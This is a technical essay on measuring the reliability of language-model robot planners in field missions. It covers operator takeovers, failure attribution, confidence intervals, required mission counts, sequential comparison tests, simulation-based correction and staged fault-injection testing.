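A safety operator prevents damage and injuries, but a takeover produces what statisticians call a censored observation, because nobody sees what the robot would have done next. If the operator stops the robot a metre from a curb, nobody finds out whether it would have turned away, crossed safely or tipped over.

Suppose a planner attempts 20 missions. It completes 12 and fails 3 without a takeover, and the operator takes over in the other 5. The unaided success rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Without an operator, the planner might have completed anywhere from 12 to 17 missions, or 60% to 85%. A claim about how often the planner succeeds without a takeover has to use the 60%. The range helps when comparing planners, because it shows how much of the difference in their success rates could be due to a cautious operator.

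To narrow the range, the operator can give a reason for each takeover as it happens, and a second person can judge from the video whether a collision was likely. The team can also simulate the next few seconds from the logged position if the simulator includes the obstacle. A run with a takeover that seems unnecessary in hindsight should still not count as an unaided success, since reviewers who want the planner to do well may be too generous.

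A takeover can also make the rest of the mission easier. In one Mobipick experiment, the instruction was to "pick any tool I can use to screw with." The planner chose a screwdriver over a power drill, even though its prompt specified that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The arm would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The planner detected the stop and waited. When the user released the stop, the robot tried for the screwdriver again. The user then asked for the drill, and the robot picked it up. If this run were scored only on its final state, it would count as a success, even though a person had prevented a collision and chosen the tool.

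Some teams also use human corrections as training data. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot training, notes that these interventions could also serve as records of failure, but it keeps evaluation and data collection in separate phases. Its real-world evaluations use 50 starting states that do not appear in the training data.

### Time in autonomous mode

Field studies sometimes report the percentage of time a robot drove itself. This is a poor substitute for the unaided success rate, as the two long office-park missions by Cladera and colleagues illustrate. A drone helped map the site, and the ground robot looked for construction in one mission and people in the other.

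| | Construction | People |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 765 m | 695 m |
| Duration | 2,097 s | 2,390 s |
| Time in autonomous mode | 90% | 93% |
| Time under manual control (calculated) | About 210 s | About 170 s |
| User interactions | 21 | 19 |
| Queries to the language model | 41 | 37 |

Cladera and colleagues do not report the number of takeovers, so the three and a half minutes of manual control could mean one long takeover or twenty short ones. People took control in both missions, so neither succeeded unaided, despite the high percentages.

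A mission can also fail with very little manual control. In the researchers' chemical-spill test, the ground robot without a map drove itself 94.6% of the time but failed all three runs. A robot searching the wrong area may need no help to keep driving. A five-second takeover could have prevented a serious crash, yet in a 20-minute mission it still leaves 99.6% of the time autonomous.

The user interactions further complicate the result. They occurred about every 100 seconds in the construction mission and every 126 seconds in the search for people, or roughly once every 36 or 37 metres of driving in both. The robot reported its findings, and the user gave it new tasks in response. During the search for people, for example, the user told it to look 30 metres south and 50 metres east to complement the drone's flight path.

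Choosing where to search is part of planning, so the user did some of the planner's work. Cladera and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in their earlier missions, which did not use the drone, the ground robot made all the decisions itself. They present the two long missions as demonstrations of people and robots working together, and many users would want to work this way. But the results do not show how well the planner would have done with only the first instruction.

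A team can estimate the user's contribution by sorting the user's messages into answers to the planner's questions, new facts about the site, and new targets or routes. A user who sets targets or routes is doing part of the planning. A more direct test is to run several missions both with and without allowing user messages after the first instruction. If success drops sharply without them, the reliability claim should cover the planner and user together.

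### Tracing a failure to its cause

Researchers who study software agents call the search for the cause of a failed run failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. For a robot, the team can look for it with four questions:

1. When did the mission first depart from the expected state?
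2. Which component was responsible?
3. Could the planner have recovered?
4. Does the mission succeed in a replay with that fault removed?

To answer the first question, the team needs evidence from outside the planner's log. The log contains the robot's own map, so a wrong position, like the one caused by the blowing leaves, may look normal in it. Video, satellite positions and a site survey can show where the map began to differ from reality.

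The component responsible is usually the first one that received correct input and produced incorrect output. If the image model describes a damaged tower as intact and the language model repeats this, the error came from the image model. The timing of messages can also help explain a failure. Valdemar's planner could check for events only between actions, so if the battery ran low at the start of a long drive, the robot might keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended. This could look like poor planning in the log, although the planner had no way to interrupt the drive.

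The question about recovery separates the original fault from a missed chance to correct it. Blocked roads are normal outdoors, and SPINE can often find another route. If the planner gives up at a blocked road although its map shows another route, the team should record both the blockage that started the problem and the planner's decision that ended the mission.

The easiest way to test an explanation by replay is to send the language model a corrected copy of its logged input. This can show whether its next decision changes. But once the robot takes a different action, it would sense different things from those in the log, so testing the rest of the mission requires a closed-loop simulation or another run at the site.

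One successful replay may be luck, since the model's answers vary. The evidence that the input caused the mistake is much stronger if the original input leads to it in 18 of 20 replays and the corrected input does so in only 2 of 20. A replay can also fail because the mission had two faults. If the robot mislabelled the tower and then lost its radio link, the mission would still fail with only one of those faults fixed.

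Language models can help search the logs, but people still have to check the answers. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests three ways to find a software agent's mistake: giving a model the whole log, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contains the mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reviews this work and reports that even frontier models were very poor at finding the exact step where the mistake occurred. Newer models may do better, but many errors in a robot's map can't be found from a text log alone.

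*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing failures by hand as expensive and prone to inconsistency, and notes that the decisive step is often ambiguous. Two people should therefore analyse each failure separately. They must be allowed to record the cause as unknown, and the team should report how often they disagreed.

The results should include the number of failures from each cause, since planners with similar success rates can fail for different reasons. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray, running each 20 times. One succeeded 13 times, and in six of its seven failures it did not grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The other succeeded 14 times and always picked up the bar, but in all six of its failures it did not put the bar on the tray. A developer could not learn from the success rates alone that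 the first policy needs work on grasping and the second on placement.

### Two failures of SPINE-HT

Ravichandran and colleagues describe two failures of SPINE-HT in enough detail to try this method, but do not say whether the failures occurred in simulation or in the field. In one mission, the language model invented a navigation goal and the validator rejected it. The mission ended when the model ran out of attempts without producing a realisable plan. In the other, the false success mentioned earlier, the model misread a report of a failed subtask.

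| | Unrealisable goal | Failed subtask read as success |
|---|---|---|
| First departure | The model proposes an invalid goal | A robot fails to complete a subtask |
| Component responsible | Language model | Unknown for the subtask; language model for the false success |
| Chance to recover | Yes, the model had more attempts | Yes, it could have planned a corrective subtask or reported the failure |
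| Replay | Replace the goal with a valid one and continue | Correct the model's reading of the feedback and continue |

For the unrealisable goal, the team should first check whether the place existed. If it did but was missing from the map, the failure would be partly due to the mapping software. The prompt included an instruction to remove infeasible tasks from the plan, and the available actions included exploring towards a coordinate and looking for a path to an unreachable place. The model therefore had ways to recover in many situations, but the published description does not show whether any of them would have worked here.

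Replaying the original input 20 times would show how often the planner repeated the mistake. If most replays produced a valid plan, restarting the planning step with a clean history might have saved the mission. If nearly all of them failed, the developers would have to change the prompt, the map format or the model.

The false success is harder to attribute because the robot failed before the model made its mistake. One replay could change the subtask's result to a success, and another could keep the failure but replace the model's false conclusion with a corrective subtask. If the corrective subtask works, the team could have completed the mission had the model not misread the result. If no corrective subtask could work, the mission would have failed anyway, but the user should still have received an accurate report.

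The prompt may have contributed to the misreading. It included a warning that repeating a task would not help if the task had not returned the desired information, and an instruction to stop once all reasonable tasks were complete. Either line could encourage the model to finish too early. The team could test this by replaying the same feedback with and without those lines.

Checking the plan before the mission would not have prevented the false success. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin add such a check to their orchard planner because it had occasionally carried out missions that did not match the user's intent. One language model writes the plan, another independently turns the instruction into a formal specification, and software compares the two. The check finishes before the robot starts, so it cannot catch a model's later mistake about the result of a subtask.

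SPINE-HT would need a check when the model declares success. Each robot action already returns a success or failure value, so software could reject the declaration if a required subtask had failed and no later subtask had replaced it. An evaluation team can apply the same rule to its logs to find missions where the planner may have falsely reported success.

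## How many field missions a reliability claim needs

The Pennsylvania group's ground robot completed 12 of 14 outdoor missions, or 86%, but 14 missions are too few to establish that its planner is 86% reliable. A planner that succeeds 65% of the time would have about an 8% chance of completing at least 12 of 14 missions, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would have about a 15% chance of completing 12 or fewer.

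### Fourteen missions from two papers

The table of 14 missions comes from the 2025 field paper by Ravichandran and colleagues, but the runs come from two earlier papers. Cladera and colleagues report the 11 runs labelled S1 to S5, with the same outcomes and distances, and name the sites. The last column below counts only unaided successes, on the assumption that the papers mention every takeover.

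| | Mission | Site | Average distance | Completed | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Check reported activity near red houses | Range 15 | 1,200 m | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| S2 | Inspect a black vehicle on a driveway | Range 15 | 231 m | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S3 | Check whether a bridge is blocked | Buckner | 265 m | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| S4 | Look for activity near a gate | Buckner | 132 m | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
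| S5 | Find a parking lot east of the bridge | Buckner | 450 m | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S6 | Not described | Probably an office park | 303 m | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S7 | Not described | Probably an office park | 164 m | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| S8 | Not described | Probably an office park | 219 m | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | | | 12 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

By elimination, S6 to S8 should be the runs behind the 100% field score in the original SPINE paper by Ravichandran and colleagues. The three rows average 229 metres, close to the paper's average of 224 metres, and both sources mention takeovers after the robot failed to detect an obstacle. The paper describes two outdoor missions while the table has three rows, so the runs probably match, but this isn't certain. If they do, SPINE's 100% score comes from three runs, only one of which succeeded without help.

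The 14 runs may not all have tested the same system. The original paper lists GPT-4 as the language model and a RealSense as the depth camera, while Cladera and colleagues used GPT-4o and a ZED 2i camera. Pooling the runs treats them all as tests of one planner on one robot.

### The interval around 12 of 14

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact 95% interval (also called the Clopper–Pearson interval) comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes if every mission has the same probability *p* of success and the missions are independent. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which 12 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

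91p¹²(1 − p)² + 14p¹³(1 − p) + p¹⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.57

The three terms are the chances of 12, 13 and 14 successes. The upper limit is the value at which 12 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 14p¹³(1 − p) − p¹⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.98

The interval therefore runs from 57% to 98%. A common shortcut based on the normal distribution gives 86% plus or minus 18 points, but its upper limit of 104% is impossible. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies, points out that hardware trials are often too few for such large-sample approximations.

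The same calculation applies to other ways of scoring the table.

| Runs counted | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, takeovers allowed | 12 of 14 | 86% | 57% to 98% |
| All, unaided successes only | 10 of 14 | 71% | 42% to 92% |
| The 1,200 m mission | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| All other missions, takeovers allowed | 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| All other missions, unaided successes only | 9 of 11 | 82% | 48% to 98% |

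The relevant result for a claim about missions without takeover is that the planner completed 10 of 14 this way. This result is compatible with a planner that needs help or fails on more than half of its missions.

Counting runs twice would make the evidence look stronger than it is. A reviewer might add the results from all three papers (12 of 14, 9 of 11 and 3 of 3) and get 24 of 28, with every run counted twice. The rate would still be 86%, but the interval would narrow to between 67% and 96%.

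These intervals allow only for chance, not for bias from hand-picked missions or from sites that the developers used for tuning.

### What the pooled rate hides

Both failures happened in the three runs of the 1,200-metre mission. If distance made no difference, the chance of this would be 3 in 91, or about 3%. This calculation is fair only if someone decided to separate the longest mission before seeing the results. The chance that both failures would fall on the same instruction, whichever it was, is 10 in 91, or 11%. There were good reasons to expect trouble on a long mission, including drift and loss of radio contact, so it is sensible to consider it separately. But three runs can't establish how much less reliable the planner is at that distance.

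The site could also explain the difference. The long mission took place at Range 15, a large rural site with few landmarks. The robot completed three of five runs there and all six at Buckner. The two successes on the shorter Range 15 mission suggest that the site alone was not the problem, though two runs are weak evidence.

The pooled rate also depends on how often the team ran each mission. Three of the 14 runs were long. If the observed rates were exactly right, a user whose missions were half long would see an overall rate of 67% instead of 86%, and a user with no long missions would see 100%. That 100% counts runs with takeovers as successes, and both takeovers happened on short missions. A user with only short missions would have less reason to worry about drift but would still need someone nearby to stop the robot from hitting things.

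### Missions without a failure

Eleven completed missions out of eleven look reassuring, but a less reliable planner could also have produced that record. If a planner succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent missions in a row is *pⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least *p*, the team needs enough missions that a planner at exactly *p* would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all:

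pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a claim of 90% reliability, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 missions. For high success rates, the number of missions is about 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. The table also shows how many missions a team needs if it decides in advance to allow one failure. The driving times are based on SPINE's outdoor average of 1,126 seconds per mission.

| Reliability to show | Missions with no failures | Driving time | Missions if one failure is allowed |
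|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 9 hours | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 18 hours | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 94 hours | 473 |

These times exclude setting up radios, placing objects, charging batteries and waiting for rain to stop. They also assume short missions. At the speed the robot drove when it searched the office park for construction, a 1,200-metre mission takes about 55 minutes, and 59 such missions take about 54 hours.

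By the same rule, the 11 short missions support a claim that the planner completes at least 76% of such missions if takeovers are allowed. That figure may be too high, because four of the runs used the same instruction at the same bridge. If repeated runs added no information, the 11 would count as only seven missions, and the figure would fall to 65%.

A planner has to be much more reliable than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds in exactly 95% of missions has only about a 5% chance of completing 59 in a row. For an 80% chance of passing, its true success rate has to be about 99.6%. A team that expects an occasional failure should plan for more missions and permit a few failures from the start.

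The test is short when the planner is poor, because the first failure ends it. A planner that succeeds 80% of the time would, on average, first fail on the fifth mission. The team must not then start again with the same planner and publish only the run of 59 successes, because a planner that succeeds exactly 95% of the time would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the team fixes the fault, it can start a new count, but it should also report the earlier attempts.

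### Missions at the same site

The calculations so far assume independent missions, but missions at one site share its ground, trees, traffic, radio coverage and prior map. If the robot's lidar cannot detect curbs, the problem may affect every mission at a site with curbs, and missions at a site without them will not reveal it.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-site correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, the result of one mission gives no information about the others at its site. At ρ = 1, all missions at a site have the same result. With *m* missions at each site, *n* missions in total are worth about

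n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent missions. For 60 missions at six sites with ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 60 missions are worth about 21. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. For a planner with an average success rate of 90%, it means that the rates at individual sites have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

| Sites | Missions at each | Equivalent independent missions (ρ = 0.2) |
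|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 3 | 43 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 |

More missions at the same six sites would help only a little. However many the team ran, they would give no more information than 6 / 0.2 = 30 independent missions. New sites take more setup time, but they add information that repeated runs at a familiar site cannot.

If all 60 missions succeeded, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of 95% reliability for independent missions, but only about 87% with an effective number of 21. This adjustment is rough. The team could not check ρ against its own results, because a trial without failures provides no evidence about whether failures cluster by site. The team would have to take a value from earlier trials or show how the conclusion changes over a range of values.

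If a company claims reliability for only one office park, differences between sites do not matter, and all 60 missions can take place there. The number of days then matters in much the same way as the number of sites, because missions on the same windy afternoon face similar conditions, including the same leaves. Ten missions a day for six days would provide less evidence than three a day for 20 days.

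### Telling two planners apart

A comparison can need more missions than a reliability claim because both planners' results vary by chance. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, each planner needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

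missions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. To distinguish 90% from 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 missions per planner. At SPINE's average time, the two planners would need nearly 38 hours of driving.

Halving the difference a team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of missions it needs. To distinguish SPINE-HT's overall scores of 91.7% in simulation and 87.5% in the field, a team would need about 840 missions in each setting. Simulated missions are easy to run, but even if the team knew the simulated rate exactly, it would still need roughly 400 to 500 field missions. The published results therefore cannot show whether SPINE-HT is slightly less reliable outdoors.

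Tests on robot arms have run into the same limit. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared two models, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68% of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76%, but none of the statistical tests could establish that OpenVLA was better. When distracting objects were present more often, Octo's success rate was 59%, and the comparison with its original rate was also inconclusive. They calculate that if these were the true rates, they would need to allow for about 500 trials per condition. At SPINE's average mission time, 500 missions for each of two planners would take 313 hours.

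With 20 missions per planner, a team would usually miss a difference between success rates of 90% and 70%, so an inconclusive result does not show that two planners are equally good. The team should publish the interval for the difference.

### Using the same missions for both planners

A team comparing two planners can run fewer missions if both attempt the same ones. If one planner attempts mostly easy missions and the other mostly hard ones, some of the difference between their scores comes from the missions. Pairing removes this source of variation. The comparison then depends on the missions where one planner succeeds and the other fails, since the rest don't help to separate them.

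Suppose planner A succeeds on 90% of missions and planner B on 70%, with only A succeeding on 22%, only B on 2%, and both getting the same result on the remaining 76%. A paired comparison then needs roughly 40 to 45 missions per planner, compared with about 60 for an unpaired one. If the two planners' successes and failures were unrelated, pairing would save almost nothing. The saving also shrinks outdoors if conditions change between the two attempts.

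### Stopping early

Teams may also want to check results as they arrive. A team could run 20 missions per planner, test for a significant difference, and run 20 more if the result is unclear. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance to find a difference that does not exist. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% threshold, raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

Snyder and colleagues demonstrated this by repeatedly applying a standard test to simulated results as they accumulated, and the false-alarm rate exceeded its limit. Their own method, STEP, is a sequential test, which lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. Before the first trial, the evaluator sets the permitted false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials per policy. Software then calculates, for every possible combination of successes at each stage, whether to stop and choose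 one policy, stop and choose the other, or continue. The method spreads the permitted risk of error evenly over the planned trials, so the total stays within the limit whenever the test stops.

The number of trials STEP saves depends on the size of the difference in success rates. In a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP needed 19 trials of each to reach a decision when the researchers set the maximum at 50, and 23 when they set it at 500. For a larger difference, 28% compared with 80%, it needed between 8 and 13. Across the researchers' tests, STEP used up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods. In the carrot comparisons, it reached the limit of 100 trials without a decision, which is still better than declaring a winner on weak evidence.

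STEP requires success-or-failure results, which suit complete missions. *AnyRank* cites sequential comparison methods that work with measures of progress, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also concerns comparisons that use more than pass or fail. These finer scores may help a team choose between two planners sooner, but a claim about completed missions still depends on how many missions succeeded.

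All of these calculations become harder when a team compares many planners at once. Five planners form ten pairs, and if the team tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. Correcting for this makes each test stricter and so less likely to detect a real difference. *AnyRank* combines sequential trials with a procedure for testing several hypotheses to address this problem. A field team can also make fewer comparisons, for example by comparing only its two best candidates outdoors.

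Differences between sites are still a problem in a sequential test. STEP assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same set of conditions. If a team ran 20 missions at its first site and stopped because one planner was clearly ahead, the result might hold only at that site. Choosing a site at random before each pair of missions would satisfy the assumption better, but moving a van full of radios that often would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to check the results only after finishing a set of sites, as long as the statistical method accounts for the grouping of missions by site.

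### Counting failures per kilometre

A success rate counts a 132-metre mission and a 1,200-metre mission equally. An evaluator can instead divide the number of failures by the total distance. Multiplying each average distance in the Pennsylvania table by its number of runs gives a total of about 6.4 kilometres, including 3.6 kilometres from the three long runs. The two failures therefore amount to one every 3.2 kilometres, but the exact 95% interval is wide, from one every 0.9 kilometres to one every 26 kilometres.

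The long runs made up 56% of the distance, so if failures were equally likely on every metre, the chance that both failures would occur on those runs is 0.56², or about 32%. The results are therefore compatible with a constant failure rate per kilometre, and the long mission may have failed more often only because it was longer. However, the distance for the long runs may be an overestimate, because the failed runs could have ended before the robot had covered 1,200 metres.

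If the rate is constant at λ failures per kilometre, a mission of *d* kilometres succeeds with probability

P(success) = e^(−λd)

With λ = 2 / 6.4, or 0.31 failures per kilometre, the success rate is about 92% for a 250-metre mission and 69% for a 1,200-metre one. To show with 95% confidence that λ is no higher than a chosen limit, a robot has to drive about 3 divided by that limit, in kilometres, without a failure. For a limit of one failure per ten kilometres, that is 30 kilometres, or about 42 hours at SPINE's outdoor speed.

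In the best-known use of this reasoning, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate its safety, in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same formula applies to a small outdoor robot, but a robot team can study failures that are far more common, so its test is feasible.

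Counting per kilometre saves effort mainly when missions differ in length or a run can contain several failures. If the operator takes over at a curb and then lets the robot continue, the remaining distance still helps estimate how often takeovers occur. A mission score shows only that the robot didn't succeed unaided. The Pennsylvania runs included two failures and at least two takeovers, so a person had to intervene or accept a failed mission about once every 1.6 kilometres.

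The method assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful because drift and radio problems both tend to grow with distance. A hundred missions of 300 metres add up to 30 kilometres, but none tests what happens beyond 300 metres. Planning mistakes may also depend on the number of decisions rather than the distance. A team can use the failure rate per kilometre to combine missions of similar length, but it needs some long missions to check whether the rate rises with distance.

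### Correcting simulated missions with field missions

Field missions cost more to run than simulated ones, so a team may want to combine the two. The team can run the same missions in both settings, measure how far off the simulation is, and use that difference to correct a much larger set of simulated results. Pooling the results without this correction would be wrong, because a thousand simulated missions would outweigh 40 real ones and carry the simulator's errors into the answer.

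Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed such a method, SureSim, for robot arms. In its basic form, the estimate is the simulated success rate over the large set, plus the average difference between the real and simulated results on the paired missions. A general version gives the simulation a weight, *w*:

estimate = Ȳ + w(F̄ − f̄)

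Here Ȳ is the field success rate, f̄ is the simulated success rate on the same missions, and F̄ is the simulated success rate on the large set. With *w* = 1 the formula gives the basic correction, and with *w* = 0 it does not use the simulation results.

In the invented 40-mission comparison from the discussion of matched tests, the planner succeeded on 28 missions in the field (70%) and 30 in simulation (75%). The field and simulation results matched on 30 of the 40 missions. If the planner succeeds in 80% of a very large further set of simulated missions, the basic correction gives an estimated field success rate of 70 + (80 − 75), or 75%.

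That correction would make the estimate less precise than the field missions alone. The variance of a single field result is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, while the variance of the difference between a field result and its simulated counterpart is about 0.25. Although the two settings have similar overall success rates, their outcomes differ on too many individual missions.

A better weight solves this. With unlimited simulated missions, the variance of the estimate from *n* field missions is

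[Var(Y) − 2w Cov(Y, f) + w² Var(f)] / n

where *Y* and *f* are the field and simulated results of one mission. The variance is smallest when *w* = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f), which reduces it to

Var(Y)(1 − r²) / n

where *r* is the correlation between field and simulated results. This weighted estimator is known as a control variate. In the example, *w* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.38, so the estimate is 72% and the variance falls by 14%. The 40 field missions are then worth about 47. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by 25%, and one of 0.9 would reduce it by 81%.

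Badithela and colleagues saved fewer hardware trials with SureSim than this formula predicts. They tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired evaluations at a time. They added up to 700 simulated evaluations for one policy and more than 2,100 for another. For the first policy, the correlation was 0.72 and SureSim saved just over 25% of the hardware trials, while the formula predicts about half. For the second, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%. When they used only the easier starting positions for the second policy, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulation saved no hardware trials.

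Part of the shortfall arises because SureSim offers a stronger guarantee, with intervals that remain valid for small samples. The 1 − *r*² formula assumes the best weight is known, but in practice the team has to estimate both the weight and the remaining variance from the same few field missions. Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals can therefore be too narrow. In their tests with one simulator standing in for reality, the intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew.

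Correlations between simulated and real results may also be lower than these for outdoor missions. For the first policy, Badithela and colleagues averaged partial scores over five real trials per object and compared them with averages of 100 simulated trials. Averaging removes much of the random variation. They expect a poor correlation when a single hardware trial with a coarse score is matched to a single simulated trial. A field mission run once and scored only as a success or failure is close to that case.

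Even a perfect simulator has limited value if individual results are mostly luck. Suppose a planner has a 95% chance of success on half of the missions and a 75% chance on the other half, and the simulator gives these probabilities exactly. Its predictions would still have a correlation of only 0.28 with single field results, so the simulation would reduce the variance by about 8%.

The method also requires the field missions to be a random sample of the missions to which the claim applies, and the large simulated set to represent those same missions. A thousand more runs in a digital twin of one office park would not represent 20 different parks. Badithela and colleagues had a similar problem with objects, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed. They took the additional simulated objects from an online library and filtered out those without a real counterpart.

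High reliability makes it harder to use simulation to reduce the number of field missions. If a planner completes all 59 of its field missions, the field results do not vary, so the estimated best weight for the simulated results is zero. The simulated missions then have no effect on the estimate, and the team still needs all 59 field missions.

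## The sequence of tests that could establish reliability

Field missions are too slow and expensive to use for finding faults that a cheaper test would have found. A team can instead run a sequence of tests, each checking something that the earlier ones could not.

| Stage | Start when | Passing shows | Still unknown | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and log replay | The claim, score sheet and software version are fixed | The planner handles known missions and past failures | Faults missing from both the simulator and the logs | New missions produce no new kind of failure |
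| Injected faults on a real robot | The emergency stop works and simulation produces no unsafe plans | The robot recovers from the chosen faults | How often those faults occur, and faults nobody chose | The planned runs are complete, or the robot does something unsafe |
| Staged outdoor course | The robot responds safely to every injected fault | The robot completes familiar missions consistently | Whether it can work elsewhere | The robot has passed or can no longer pass |
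| Held-out missions at unfamiliar sites | The robot has passed the staged course | The planner is reliable across the claimed missions and sites | Whether success depends on the developers | The planned missions are complete, or failures exceed the limit |
| Trials by an outside team | The robot has passed at unfamiliar sites and has a written manual | Other people can get similar results | Wear, seasonal changes and rare failures | The planned missions are complete, or failures exceed the limit |
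| Long supervised service | The outside trials have succeeded | The failure rate in everyday use is acceptable | What would happen without a supervisor | The agreed period ends, a serious incident occurs, or failures exceed the limit |

After a failure, testing should restart at the earliest stage that could have caught it. For example, if the planner misreads a report at an unfamiliar site, the team adds the log to its replay tests, fixes the prompt, repeats the staged course, and no longer counts that site as unfamiliar.

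### Replayed logs and injected faults

A team that has already run field trials can use its logs in the first stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Planetary Exploration* (Planthaber, Frese and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that DFKI ran between 2008 and 2025 at analogue sites, places on Earth that resemble the Moon or Mars. It recommends making logs replayable, documenting them so that others can use them, and protecting them from loss, such as when luggage goes missing. For a language-model planner, the most useful logs are those of past failures. The team can send the saved inputs to each new version of the planner several times and check whether the old mistake returns.

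In the second stage, the team deliberately causes faults while the robot works in a closed area and someone holds an emergency stop.

| Fault | How to create it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Switch off the radio while the robot is driving | Stops or finishes the drive safely, returns to radio coverage and resumes |
| Wrong map entry | Add a road that runs through a wall, or label a lamp post as a radio tower | Deletes the road after failing to drive along it; inspects the object before reporting on it |
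| Delayed reply | Hold back the model's answer for a minute and close a gate in the meantime | Checks the plan against the current map before moving |
| Blocked path | Put a barrier across the mapped route | Finds another route or reports that it cannot pass |

DFKI's robots have dealt with long delays and lost links in the field. In Utah, a round trip over the satellite link took up to 20 seconds, compared with about two seconds for a direct link to the Moon. Planthaber and colleagues note that such delays can make TCP, a standard internet protocol, ineffective because it treats late messages as lost. A simulator that delays the planner's answers without using the real network software would miss this problem. In a lava tube on Tenerife, rock blocked the radio as soon as the robot lost its line of sight to the entrance. The robot therefore explored towards a set goal by itself, then returned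 to the entrance to deliver its data and receive the next goal.

Ravichandran and colleagues also designed SPINE-HT to tolerate some lost links. Only the base station needs an internet connection, and robots can leave radio range during a mission. The test team should still cut the link at different points in the mission, because a robot that can finish a subtask alone may be unable to get its next one.

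The faults should also vary. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) tested a walking robot with ROAM, a system in which a vision-language model rates how risky different kinds of ground and objects are. They shifted the planned route into bushes, blocked a path with barriers, put up construction signs and laid a mannequin in the robot's way. With the mannequin in a fixed position, the robot reached its goal in all ten trials without touching it. When the researchers varied the mannequin's position and posture, the robot still reached its goal in all ten trials but lightly touched the mannequin in three. This difference could be due to chance, but a team that always uses the same obstacle in the same place could easily miss such a weakness.

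Injected faults show how often the robot recovers, but not how often it will need to. If fault *i* occurs in a share *q*ᵢ of missions and the robot recovers from a share *r*ᵢ of those faults, the failure rate from known faults is roughly

Σ qᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

as long as two faults rarely occur in the same mission. Suppose the robot loses its link in 10% of missions and recovers in 16 of 20 injected cases. Lost links would then cause about 2% of missions to fail. Without injecting the fault, the team would need about 200 missions to observe 20 lost links. The formula omits faults that nobody thought to inject, as blowing leaves once were.

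### Repeated runs on a staged course

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has helped develop test methods for response robots, which emergency crews send into dangerous places. The standards organisation ASTM publishes the methods. According to NIST, each method tests one requirement in isolation, and teams can compare results from different sites and times.

One test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) measures whether a robot can maintain its speed along a 24-metre line and around obstacles. A robot needs at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one, or 30 with three to demonstrate 80% reliability with 80% confidence.

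These numbers make sense as a single test that can continue after a fault. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of completing the first 10 repetitions without a fault. If the tester can continue to 20 and then 30 repetitions, the robot's overall chance of passing rises to 19.5%, which matches the stated confidence of 80%. The tester can stop at the fourth fault, because the robot can no longer pass.

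NIST's slides on *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* tell testers to keep the robot's configuration the same for the whole set of tests, typically more than 20. This reveals trade-offs, such as a change that helps the robot on stairs but slows it on flat ground. The same applies to a planner's prompt, because advice that improves one kind of mission can make another worse.

The operator must also work out of sight and hearing of the robot. This suits a language-model planner, because the user then knows only what the robot reports. But NIST uses expert operators to measure the best possible performance, which would be misleading here because an expert might word every request in the way the planner handles best.

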